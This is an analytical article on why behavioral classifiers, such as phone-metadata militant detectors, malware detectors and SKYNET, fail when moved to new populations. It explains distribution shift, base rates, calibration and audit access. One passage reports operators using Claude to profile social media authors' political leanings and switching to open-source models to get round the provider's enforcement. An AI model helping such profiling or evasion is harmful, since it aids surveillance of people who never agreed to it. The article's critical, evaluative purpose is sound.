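# How behavioral classifiers perform when exported to new populations

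## What is a behavioral classifier, and what does exporting one change?

A behavioral classifier is a model or scoring rule that infers something unseen about a person from records of what that person has done. The records may cover phone calls, payments, journeys, social media posts or past offenses. The classifier may be used to identify a present trait, such as poverty or membership of an armed group, or to predict a future act, such as missing a loan repayment or committing a violent crime. Banks, courts, aid agencies, police forces and intelligence services all use behavioral classifiers.

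Developers build a classifier on one set of people, the source population. Exporting it means applying it to a different set, the target population, in another country, culture or conflict. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) tracked international trade in surveillance AI, a category wider than behavioral classifiers. They found that China exports substantially more of it than other countries do, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it. An exported classifier also reflects decisions that someone made about the source population, few of which are visible in the score it produces.

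### From phone record to flag

In a hypothetical case, a security agency builds a model to find members of an armed group among its country's mobile subscribers, and later sells the model to an agency abroad. A similarly built real model can serve as a check on this example. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) used phone records to find the poorest subscribers in rural Togo, so that the government could send them emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic.

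The classifier uses call metadata. For each call, the operator logs both numbers, the time, the duration and the cell tower, but not what the callers said. Interpreting these records already depends on habits in the source population. Each SIM card may belong to one person in the source country, while in the target country families may share a card or traders may carry several. The Togo team also discarded as spammers any number that averaged more than 100 calls or 100 texts a day. That rule was sensible in Togo but might exclude a busy taxi dispatcher elsewhere.

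Software then turns each subscriber's records into features, the numbers the model uses. The hypothetical agency might count contacts, the share of calls after midnight and the towers a phone uses in a week. The Togo model had between 857 and 1,042 features per subscriber, and the number and share of calls from each of the country's 40 prefectures were among the most influential. Those prefecture features have no counterpart abroad, so a buyer would have to drop them or invent substitutes that the model was not trained on.

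The agency next needs labels, the recorded answers that the model learns to predict. Suppose it has the phone numbers of 400 people who were convicted of membership or named by informers. It marks these "member". It then draws several thousand other subscribers at random and marks them "not a member", only because nobody suspects them. Compiling the list of members involves deciding whether paying the group a levy, or driving a cousin who fights, counts as membership. In Togo, the researchers could ask people about their circumstances. They surveyed 8,915 subscribers, but their label was still an estimate, from a formula using household assets and demographics that captured roughly 48 percent of the variation in consumption.

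In training, an algorithm searches for the combination of features that best predicts the labels. Aiken and colleagues used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They tested the model by cross-validation, splitting the sample into five parts, training on four, predicting the fifth, and repeating until each part had been predicted. This guards against a model that has only memorized its examples, but it doesn't show how the model would perform in a different population, because all five parts come from the same one. Testing a finished model on people from another place, period or setting is called external validation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for medicine in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

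The trained model gives every subscriber a score, often expressed as a probability. Scores are generally higher when members make up a larger share of the training examples, and in the invented case the agency chose that share for convenience.

A threshold then converts scores into flags. Togo's program had money for 29 percent of registrants in the eligible areas, so the evaluation set the cut-off to select the 29 percent who looked poorest. A threshold can also depend on how many false positives are acceptable. In Van Calster and colleagues' example of an ovarian tumor model, clinicians often recommend advanced surgery from a 10 percent probability of cancer upward, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. A security agency's threshold reflects both how many analysts it employs and how serious it considers a wrongful arrest. The flag goes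 to someone who opens a file, taps a phone or sends a patrol.

When the foreign agency runs the finished model on its own subscribers, only the phone records are new. The choice of features, the definition of "member", the fitted relation between the two, the level of the scores and the threshold all come from the source population. Any difference between the two populations in features, labels or the relation between them, known as distribution shift, can therefore cause errors. Shift can also occur over time within one country. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that the share of selected people who were truly poor fell by 10 to 14 percent when the model or the phone data was about 18 months out of date. Losses of that size nearly cancel the advantage that phone data had over choosing people by where they live.

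### Identity, affiliation and future conduct

How far anyone can check a model depends on what it infers. The easiest inference to check is identity, meaning which person a voice, face or phone belongs to. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by the AI company Anthropic, describes a surveillance platform that a consultant built for Mali's state intelligence service. One part recognizes phone users by voice across different SIM cards, and another matches people against the national biometric registry. A tester could run the system on volunteers whose identity is certain and count the mistakes.

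The Malian platform, which covers roughly 25 million SIM cards, also infers clandestine meetings. This is close to inferring affiliation, meaning whether a person belongs to a group or shares its cause. The Brennan Center's *LAPD Documents Show What One Social Media Surveillance Firm Promises Police* (2021) reports that Voyager Labs, a social media monitoring firm, offered police something similar, claiming that posts and friend lists can predict "extremism". Inferences about affiliation are hard to test because armed groups publish no membership rolls, people join by degrees, and those who belong have reason to deny it. If labels come from arrests, informers and analysts' judgment, a test measures agreement with earlier suspicion. For example, if the analysts always treated late-night calls as a bad sign, a model that flags late-night callers will do well on their labels whether or not the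 analysts were right. Some of the people marked "not a member" may also be members whom nobody caught.

When a classifier scores someone's future conduct, the true label does not exist yet. The label comes later, from a recorded event that stands in for the conduct. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists such substitutions. For example, COMPAS, a tool for deciding on pretrial release and bail in the United States, is meant to predict pretrial risk, but it predicts re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. Arrests depend on policing as well as on behavior.

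Acting on a forecast also removes some of the evidence of whether it was right. Lenders see defaults only among applicants whose loans they funded, and courts see re-arrests only among defendants they released, as *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out. If police detain a man because of a high score, no one can observe whether he would have done what it predicted if left free.

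### Measuring a model on 1,000 people

As an invented example, suppose someone learned which of 1,000 subscribers in the target country belong to the armed group, and that 40 do. The base rate, the share of people who truly have the trait, is then 4 percent. The imported model gives each person one of three probabilities of belonging to the group, and the agency flags everyone above a threshold of 50 percent.

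| Predicted probability of membership | People | Members | Non-members | Actual share of members |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% (flagged) | 80 | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 10% | 200 | 6 | 194 | 3% |
| 1% | 720 | 2 | 718 | 0.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 4% |

The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of members the model flags: 32 of 40, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-members it flags: 48 of 960, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are members: 32 of 80, or 40 percent. A seller can truthfully advertise the 5 percent even though three in five flags are wrong, and a buyer can easily take it to mean that 19 flags in 20 are right. Precision also depends on the base rate. If the group had 4 members per thousand and the other two rates stayed the same, about 3 of 53 flagged people would be members, or about 6 percent.

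AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well the scores rank members above non-members, without using a threshold. It is the share of all member and non-member pairs in which the member has the higher score, with a tie counted as half. Here the count is 35,560 out of 38,400 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.93. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The Togo model, which was useful in practice, had an AUC of 0.70 and missed 53 percent of the people it was meant to find.

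The invented model ranks people very well, but its probabilities are badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match the frequencies that occur. Of the people to whom it gives an 80 percent chance of membership, only 40 percent are members. Its probabilities add up to 91 expected members, but there are only 40. The AUC doesn't reflect these errors because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every probability from the ovarian tumor model by 100. The AUC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would no longer qualify for advanced surgery.

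Real models can rank people about equally well and still differ in how accurately they estimate risk. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, whose AUCs all lay between 0.81 and 0.84. One of them overestimated risk over part of its range, and another underestimated it. How much this matters depends on the use. A cash program with a fixed budget only has to rank applicants by need, whereas an agency that questions everyone above 50 percent needs that estimate to match the actual risk. Yet developers tend not to report calibration. In *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis*, a review of models for a parasitic disease, every model had a ranking measure, but the reviewers could reproduce the comparison of estimated with actual risks for only one.

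### What the buyer receives

Whether a buyer can make such measurements depends on the form of the export. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to a system's inner workings. It adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

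| Form of export | What the buyer can inspect | What tends to stay with the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model on the buyer's machines | Outputs on any local case; inner workings if the seller has not sealed them | Source records, labels, internal test results |
| Scoring checklist | Every item and the instructions for rating | The cases behind the items |
| Method retrained locally | Local records, labels and the fitted model | Little, if the method is public |
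| Hosted service | Outputs for the queries it sends | The model, its training data, later changes to both |

In 2017 Epic, an American health technology company, released a finished sepsis prediction model with a claimed AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 in 2021, as Wang and colleagues recount, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Wong and colleagues could test the model without seeing inside it because they knew which patients had developed sepsis. The buyer of a model meant to identify members of an armed group may have no equivalent information. Full white-box access would not fill that gap, because a model's weights can't be used to tell whether the informers behind the labels told the truth.

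A buyer can read every factor in a checklist, but the result also depends on the person filling in the form. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six tools. Five guide a professional's judgment through a set of factors, and the sixth is a statistical scale. In research settings, raters agreed well, with kappa values (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76 to 0.93, but one of the two studies in working conditions found values as low as 0.47.

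Retraining a method on local data replaces most of what was derived from the source population. Aiken and colleagues, for example, refitted published techniques to Togolese surveys. Retraining requires a supply of trustworthy local labels, and an agency that had plenty of those for an armed group would have less need to import a classifier.

Hosted services give the buyer the least information about the classifier. Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The account's user gave Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, about 25 social media posts at a time from people in Iran and the Gulf, and asked for each author's demographic group, location and political leanings, with confidence ratings. In such cases the source population is whatever text the general model learned from, and nothing guarantees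 that answers rated 80 percent confident are right 80 percent of the time.

Queries can still test that. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat query access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, partly because it lets an auditor try hypothetical cases before deployment. They concede that query access cannot show whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for those specific cases.

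A host can also end the service, as Anthropic did with that account. Mali's platform runs on local models, so banning its builder did not stop the platform. Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, reports that Anthropic has seen other operators switch to open-source models once its enforcement hindered them.

### Why direct tests are scarce

Agencies that score people as threats rarely publish error rates. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which focuses on the United Kingdom, had to rely on leaked documents, cryptic procurement requests and public statements to work out what intelligence services do. The best-known systems, the US National Security Agency's SKYNET and the Israeli military's Lavender, also became public through leaks and insiders.

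The open literature on extremism does not supply the missing evidence. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found 20 eligible studies, with an average of 58 participants, but none in which researchers scored people first and then waited to see who turned violent. Nearly all the samples came from publicly available material such as news reports. Scores on one tool, the TRAP-18, correlated strongly with violence (a pooled 0.62), but raters filled in the form after the outcome was known. Clesle et al. (2024), whose review also covers computational algorithms, found that data on predictive validity were "seldom available".

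Measured evidence about moving a behavioral classifier between populations therefore comes mostly from fields where the true outcome can be checked. Lenders record repayment, police forces record re-arrests, a passport can confirm a face, and a household survey can measure poverty. Results from these fields probably overstate how well threat models transfer, because their outcomes are more common, their labels are easier to verify, and few borrowers try as hard to avoid looking like defaulters as members of a clandestine group try to avoid detection. So a large loss of accuracy in credit scoring or crime forecasting is a serious warning about threat models, but a small loss offers little reassurance.

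## Why does a model that worked in one population fail in another?

Suppose the security agency finds that its model's predictions depend mostly on how often people change SIM cards. Members of the armed group change them often to avoid wiretaps, and few other people do. The agency reduces the model to a rule that flags anyone who has used more than five SIM cards in a year. In the source country, the rule flags 90 percent of members and 1 percent of everyone else. An agency in another country then buys the rule.

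Some notation helps to separate the ways the rule can fail there. X is what the records show about a person, in this case whether that person changes cards frequently. Y is the person's true status, which is 1 for a member and 0 for anyone else. P(X) describes how common each pattern of behavior is, P(Y) is the base rate, and P(Y|X) is the probability that someone with a given record is a member. Training a classifier means estimating P(Y|X) from source data.

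*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X), label shift (or base-rate shift) as a change in P(Y), and concept shift as a change in P(Y|X). It adds that almost every real case is an unknown mixture of all three.

### A different mix of people

In covariate shift, the mix of behaviors differs between populations, but people who behave the same way are equally likely to belong to the group the classifier is meant to identify. Suppose that some frequent card changers are traders who cross the border every week and use local cards on each side. In both countries, 90 percent of the changers who stay on their side belong to the group, compared with 2 percent of those who cross. The source country has 5,000 changers who stay and 500 who cross, so 4,510 of the 5,500, or 82 percent, are members.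 The target country has 500 who stay and 5,000 who cross, so only 550 of the 5,500, or 10 percent, are members.

If the operator's records show border crossings, this is a covariate shift. A model that uses crossings as a feature doesn't need to learn anything new about either kind of person, although it will have learned about traders from only 500 examples. If the records don't show crossings, the two kinds of people look identical, and the probability that a frequent changer is a member falls from 82 to 10 percent, which is a concept shift. The people are the same in both cases, so the type of shift depends partly on what the operator logs.

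Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deliberately produced this effect with US census records. They trained a model to predict who was employed in West Virginia, leaving out educational attainment, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70 to 61 percent. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included was 70 percent accurate in Maryland.

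### A rarer trait

A change in the base rate can ruin the rule's flags even if the rule works exactly as well abroad as at home. Bayes' rule gives the precision from the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate b:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of the population who are members and get flagged. The denominator adds the non-members who get flagged. For 100,000 people, the formula gives these results:

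| Population | Members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Source: base rate 5%, detection 90%, false alarms 1% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| Target: base rate 0.1%, same detection and false alarms | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Target: base rate 0.1%, detection 70%, false alarms 3% | 100 | 70 | 2,997 | 2% |

Members trigger the source rule 90 times as often as non-members, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 90. In the source country, that turns odds of 1 to 19 into nearly 5 to 1. In the target country, it turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 1 to 11. If detection also falls to 70 percent and false alarms rise to 3 percent, a flag multiplies the odds by only 23, and the agency investigates about 43 innocent people for each member it finds.

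Classifiers may often be exported to populations with a lower base rate than the one they were trained on. A developer needs many confirmed members of a group to train on and is likely to find them in a country with an active conflict, while a buyer may want early warning in a place where the group barely exists.

Accuracy, the share of all people whom a model classifies correctly, barely reflects the decline in performance. It falls only from 98.6 percent in the first row of the table to 97.0 percent in the last, because nearly everyone is a non-member whom the rule does not flag.

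By the definitions above, a base-rate shift normally causes a concept shift too. When members become fifty times rarer, the probability that a frequent changer is a member falls from 83 to 8 percent, even though members and non-members each behave as before. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for this kind of concept shift by recalculating the probabilities, but not for one caused by an unknown change in how either group behaves.

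### The same record with another meaning

Suppose calls between rival networks are expensive in the target country, so students and taxi drivers collect cards to call everyone cheaply. The false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 3 percent. Shops there must also take a fingerprint for every new card, so some members keep the card they have, and the detection rate falls from 90 to 70 percent. The rule still describes the source country well, but in the target country it has the rates in the last row of the table.

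People can also behave the same way in both countries and leave different records. If a family shares one handset and each person inserts a card to make calls, software that counts cards per handset records one person who changes cards often. A member who moves to a rival network disappears from the records of the only operator that cooperates with the agency, and looks like a customer who canceled. Fighting may destroy cell towers and their logs in the districts where the group is strongest. If the software fills these gaps with zeros, the people most likely to be members appear never to change cards. Cai and colleagues list changed measurement error as one cause of concept shift, along with changes in user behavior and in unrecorded factors.

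The definition of the label may differ too. If the source agency labeled everyone convicted of membership a "member", its model estimates who resembles those convicted people. The buyer may want to find only fighters, or everyone who pays the group a levy. A local test alone doesn't resolve this, because some of the errors it counts will come from the different definitions of "member".

Finally, people may change their behavior because someone is scoring it, as phone users did in a Kenyan field experiment that tied payments to their habits. Members who learn that frequent card changes attract attention can stop changing cards, while traders and students, unaware of this, continue as before. The classifier then detects fewer members but raises just as many false alarms. A test before deployment can miss this shift, because the deployment causes it. Members may also already know about the rule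 from the source country when the buyer receives it.

### Malware detectors outside the laboratory

Several of these mechanisms appear together in a measured case from computer security, where malware writers also try to avoid detection. Behavioral malware detectors judge a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it opens and which processes it starts. Developers usually train them on recordings from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs safely.

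Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested three such designs on recordings from real Windows computers in more than 100 countries, which an antivirus company had collected between January and July 2018. With the false-alarm rate held at 1 percent, sandbox-trained detectors caught about 95 percent of malware in sandbox recordings and about 17 percent on real machines. For the design that did best on real machines, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.78. Its detection rates show where the loss came from:

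| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malware detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---:|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 93.2% |
| Sandbox | Sandbox, with the mix of malware families found on real machines | 63.2% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | 16.7% |
| Real machines | Real machines | 49.5% |

The drop from 93 to 63 percent is due to a harder mix of malware. Antivirus products screen out well-known programs with simpler checks, so the behavioral detector judges only the harder ones that remain. The harmless programs were also difficult, because almost 8 percent came from Microsoft, and nearly all of those were updates to its own antivirus product, which alter sensitive parts of a computer much as an attack would. A threat model would have a similar problem if a seller tested it on the general public and a buyer used it on travelers who had already passed an ordinary security check.

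Kaya and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to differences in how programs behave in the two environments. Some of these differences were artifacts of the lab setup. In one sandbox, 9 percent of the training programs left traces of a file that appears to belong to the Sogou web browser, and all of those programs were malware. On real machines, 0.2 percent of programs left such traces, and none of them was malware. The file probably reflected the software installed in that sandbox, but in the detector's training data it was a strong indicator of malware.

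Other differences came from evasion by malware writers, which distorted the training data before anyone deployed the model. The researchers cite an estimate that 40 to 80 percent of malware tries to avoid sandbox analysis, often by stopping early when it recognizes a sandbox. The detectors therefore learned to treat very short recordings as suspicious. This raised their scores in the laboratory but was useless on real machines, where the same malware ran in full.

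Inconsistent labels affected even the detectors trained on real machines. The researchers counted a program as malware if more than five antivirus engines flagged it. That rule labeled 6 of the 19 training programs from Roblox, a legitimate game platform, as malware, but none of the 29 Roblox programs in the later test set. A trained detector still gave those 29 programs an average malware score of 40 percent.

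The 17 percent figure overstates how well the detectors would do without data from real machines. The researchers needed that data to hold false alarms at 1 percent, which requires knowing which programs are harmless, and they also used it to choose the best-performing versions of each detector. When they chose versions by sandbox performance instead, as a seller without field data would have to, the same design detected only 7.5 to 14.2 percent, depending on which sandboxes they used for training and selection. The real-machine test included only about 400 malicious programs, but that is plenty to detect so large a gap.

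### Dividing up a loss of performance

Cai and colleagues' method, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), estimates how much of a model's drop in performance comes from a change in the mix of people and how much from a change in how their records relate to the outcome. It needs labels for some people in the target population, but fewer than training a new model would require.

Suppose 80 percent of people in the source country are settled and 20 percent are border traders. The model misclassifies 5 percent of the settled people and 10 percent of the traders, so its overall error is 6 percent. In the target country, these shares are reversed. The model still misclassifies 5 percent of the settled people, but it now misclassifies 30 percent of the traders, so its overall error is 25 percent.

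DISDE constructs a shared population that gives most weight to records common in both places. If a kind of record has frequency p in the source and q in the target, its weight is proportional to p × q / (p + q). Here the result is half settled people and half traders. The method then moves from source to target in three steps:

| Step | Error before | Error after | Kind of shift |
|---|---:|---:|---|
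| Change the source mix to the shared mix, keeping source error rates | 6% | 7.5% | Covariate |
| Keep the shared mix, but change to target error rates | 7.5% | 17.5% | Concept |
| Change the shared mix to the target mix, keeping target error rates | 17.5% | 25% | Covariate |

Of the 19 points lost, 10 come from concept shift and 9 from covariate shift. The exact split depends on how one defines the shared population, but Cai and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other reasonable definitions.

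The comparison works only for records that occur in both populations. If nobody in the source country used mobile money, the source data can't provide an estimate of a heavy mobile-money user's probability of membership to compare with the target. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails here. Their alternative matches the two populations so that most of the weight falls on pairs of similar records, then compares the labels within those pairs. Given labeled samples from both populations, it estimates covariate and concept shift and provides an upper bound on the error in the target. They tested it on enzyme data and two image collections, so its value for records of human behavior is still unknown.

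### Which shift does the most damage?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies DISDE to tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, as phone features are. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census records and traffic data, mostly to test models trained in one place on data from another. The paper examines 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Concept shift was the main cause in 80 percent of the pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87 percent according to its results.

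The closest example to an export is a model trained on New York taxi trips and tested in Bogotá. It lost 16 points of accuracy, all from concept shift. A model of public health insurance coverage lost 6 points when moved from 2010 to 2017 data, and only 13 percent of that loss came from concept shift.

Liu and colleagues suspect that models fail in new populations because their data lacks important features. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, while a row of census data omits much of what determines someone's income. An income model lost 10.3 points of accuracy when moved from California to Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 after the researchers added a feature for how well each person spoke English. Phone records are more like census data than photographs, since they show that someone changed SIM cards but not why.

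*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 7,650 pairs of places and again found concept shift more common. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the two teams share members and both used US census data.

Across 15 tasks in TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, models lost more accuracy when the base rate changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The loss had no clear relation to their measures of covariate or concept shift, though they found tentative signs that covariate shift explains more of the remaining loss than concept shift does.

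Part of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies classify shifts. A change in the base rate normally changes P(Y|X) as well, so DISDE can count as concept shift what Gardner and colleagues count as label shift. The benchmarks also cover different moves. TableShift includes moves between schools, racial groups and types of health insurance. Its moves between US regions lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points for predicting income and 2.6 for predicting who voted. Neither benchmark shows how often models fail when moved, because both teams selected cases in which accuracy had fallen.

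TableShift and WhyShift also differ on whether good performance at home predicts good performance elsewhere. In TableShift, the correlation between the two is 0.81. In WhyShift, the relation is often weak. When versions of a road-accident model were moved from California to Oregon, accuracy in California explained only 4 percent of the variation in accuracy in Oregon. TableShift pooled many tasks, and easy tasks tend to stay easy in a new population, whereas WhyShift compared many versions of a model on one move. A buyer choosing between products for one country is making the same kind of comparison as WhyShift, so the product with the best results at home may not be the best one for that buyer.

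### What unlabeled records can reveal

The buyer usually has millions of phone records but very few labels. If the seller shares its source records, the buyer can detect covariate shift without labels by pooling the records from both countries and training a second classifier to predict which country each one came from. If this classifier does well, the features it relies on show where the populations differ. Accuracy no better than chance means it found no difference in the features.

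Such a warning may not help much. Kaya and colleagues tried a related method, which sets aside programs that look unfamiliar and classifies only the rest. At a setting that set aside 15 percent of sandbox recordings, it set aside 68 percent of the malware recordings and 46 percent of the harmless recordings from real machines. The detector still caught only 26 percent of the remaining malware.

Unlabeled records generally can't reveal concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), because they don't include the outcome Y. Suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 subscribers in the target country change cards frequently. The records are consistent with more than one probability of the outcome among those 3,000 subscribers.

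| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Members among the 3,000 frequent changers | 2,700 | 30 |
| Members among the other 97,000 | 300 | 2,970 |
| All members | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Detection rate of the SIM-card rule | 90% | 1% |
| Precision of the SIM-card rule | 90% | 1% |

In country A, members change cards to avoid wiretaps. In country B, they keep their old cards to avoid the fingerprint check, and most people who change cards often do it to collect promotional credit. The records are identical person by person, so any calculation that uses only the records and the model gives the same answer for both countries. An estimate of precision that is right for A is therefore off by 89 points for B. Knowing the base rate wouldn't help, since both countries have 3,000 members. Adding another feature wouldn't help either, unless the buyer already understands how it relates to membership.

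A few labels would settle the question. If the buyer could find out whether ten randomly chosen frequent changers were members, it would expect nine to be members in country A and probably none in country B. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that a small validation sample from the target "goes a long way". For an armed group, though, even ten reliable labels may be hard to get.

Any method that estimates performance without labels therefore has to assume something about how the populations differ. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes methods based on a model's confidence, on the distance between source and target data, and on agreement between models. Confidence is informative only if predictions made with 80 percent confidence are right about as often in the new population as in the source population. Distance helps only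 if errors grow with it in a predictable way, and country B's records could look just like the source country's even if the model made more errors there. Agreement helps only if models make different mistakes, but models that all learned from the source country would agree about frequent changers in country B and all be wrong.

An analyst might also assume that only the base rate has changed. If the model detects 90 percent of members and falsely flags 1 percent of everyone else, 1,089 flags among 100,000 people imply 100 members. But if detection has fallen to 70 percent and false alarms have risen to 3 percent, a population with the same 100 members produces 3,067 flags. An analyst who still trusts the old rates would estimate that the country has about 2,300 members, and might mistake the model's failure for a growing insurgency.

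*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for accepting a model without local labels. The provider uses labeled source data to learn how signals such as the model's confidence relate to whether its answers are correct. It then applies that relation to the buyer's unlabeled records to estimate the model's accuracy on them. The verdict is "suitable" if the test rejects the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On a collection of satellite images, the method detected every loss of accuracy greater than 3 percent.

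Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee the estimated chances of a correct answer will hold in the target population without assumptions about how that population differs from the source. The filter would return the same result for countries A and B if given the same source data.

The filter also measures accuracy, which is a poor criterion when the trait is rare. The SIM-card rule's accuracy falls by only 1.6 points between the first and last rows of the base-rate table. A filter with a 3-point margin would accept the rule even if it estimated accuracy perfectly, although 98 percent of the people the rule flags in the target country are innocent.

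## What is known about systems that score people as militants or gang members?

The invented SIM-card rule has a real counterpart. In 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched about 55 million phones in Pakistan for people who used them the way al-Qaeda's couriers did. The Intercept published their slides, *SKYNET* (2012), in 2015. Most of the detail about a later system, Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to identify militants in Gaza, comes from anonymous officers. Court filings contain the full scoring rules for another later system, the Alien Enemy Validation Guide, a US form for identifying members of a Venezuelan gang.

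These sources are relevant to exports because, in each case, officials may have applied a profile to people who differed from those it was based on. None of them describes the sale of a finished model to another country.

### SKYNET: seven couriers and 55 million phones

The analysts started with seven pairs of identifiers, each a phone number and a SIM card's identity number, which they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. From metadata they computed 80 features per phone. One feature, the number of different cell towers a phone used, showed that the couriers traveled more than typical Pakistani subscribers. The analysts ignored whether a phone had contacted a known suspect because they wanted to find different people who behaved similarly.

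Their first detector averaged the couriers' features into a single profile and scored other phones by how closely they matched it. They tested it by cross-validation, leaving out one courier at a time and comparing that courier's score with those of random Pakistani phones. They assumed that every random phone belonged to an innocent person.

Early experiments gave an equal error rate of 10 to 20 percent, meaning that at the threshold where the system missed the same share of couriers as it flagged of innocent people, both shares were 10 to 20 percent. The analysts then limited the innocent group to phones they had seen in Pakistan, had not seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and had not linked to the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States and four English-speaking allies). They wrote that performance against these phones was "much worse".

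This is a population-shift result, because the couriers and the method stayed the same and only the innocent people changed. The slides don't describe the earlier comparison group, but the new exclusions suggest that it included foreigners and people who traveled abroad, whose phone records would be easy to distinguish from a courier's. The records of a Pakistani truck driver who shuttles between cities are much harder to distinguish. In the notation above, the distribution of X among people with Y = 0 changed, which raises the false-alarm rate without changing the detection rate. A buyer abroad would face the same problem.

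The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. They compared the detectors in a table:

| Detector | False alarms when it misses half the couriers | Mean reciprocal rank of couriers | Phones already under surveillance in top 500 | In top 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random order | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
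| Average profile, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | – | – |
| Average profile, outgoing activity only | 43% | 1/27,000 | – | – |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers plus phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The first two numerical columns come from a test on 100,000 phones and the last two from a run on all 55 million. Among 55 million phones, a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent means about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008 percent means about 4,400. If the 55 million included 100 couriers, the random forest with the lower rate would flag 50 of them along with about 4,400 other phones, for a precision of about 1 percent. The other random forest's precision would be about 0.05 percent.

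Even these rates are based on very little data. In a test on 100,000 phones, 0.008 percent is eight phones. The detection rate is based on seven couriers. If a detector finds four of seven, its true rate for similar couriers could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each courier's position in the ranking, is just as uncertain. It would be about 1/10, as reported, if one courier came second, another came fifth and the other five were far down the list.

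The analysts chose the extra training phones by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones that had "interesting" travel patterns. The classifier also measured travel, so the labels depended partly on the behavior it was supposed to discover. It is unclear from the slides whether the analysts tested the final model only on the original seven couriers. If the test also included the added phones, the improvement from 0.18 to 0.008 percent partly reflects how the analysts chose them.

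The analysts had no true labels for the run on 55 million phones, so they counted how many top-ranked phones were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500, where a random order would produce 0.64 on average, and took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The ranking clearly favored phones that interested the agency, but the random figure implies that about one phone in 780 was tasked, which is far too many for tasking to mean that someone was a courier. Some of the 21 may also have been phones that the analysts had just added to the training data, and the other 479 had no confirmed status.

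One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore as probably belonging to Ahmad Zaidan, and lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Muslim Brotherhood. A reporter who meets militant leaders may make the same journeys as a courier who carries their messages, and metadata doesn't record why someone traveled. The membership listing must have come from other intelligence, because a phone classifier doesn't determine whether someone belongs to the Muslim Brotherhood. Anyone who checked the classifier against that intelligence would have counted Zaidan as a correct identification.

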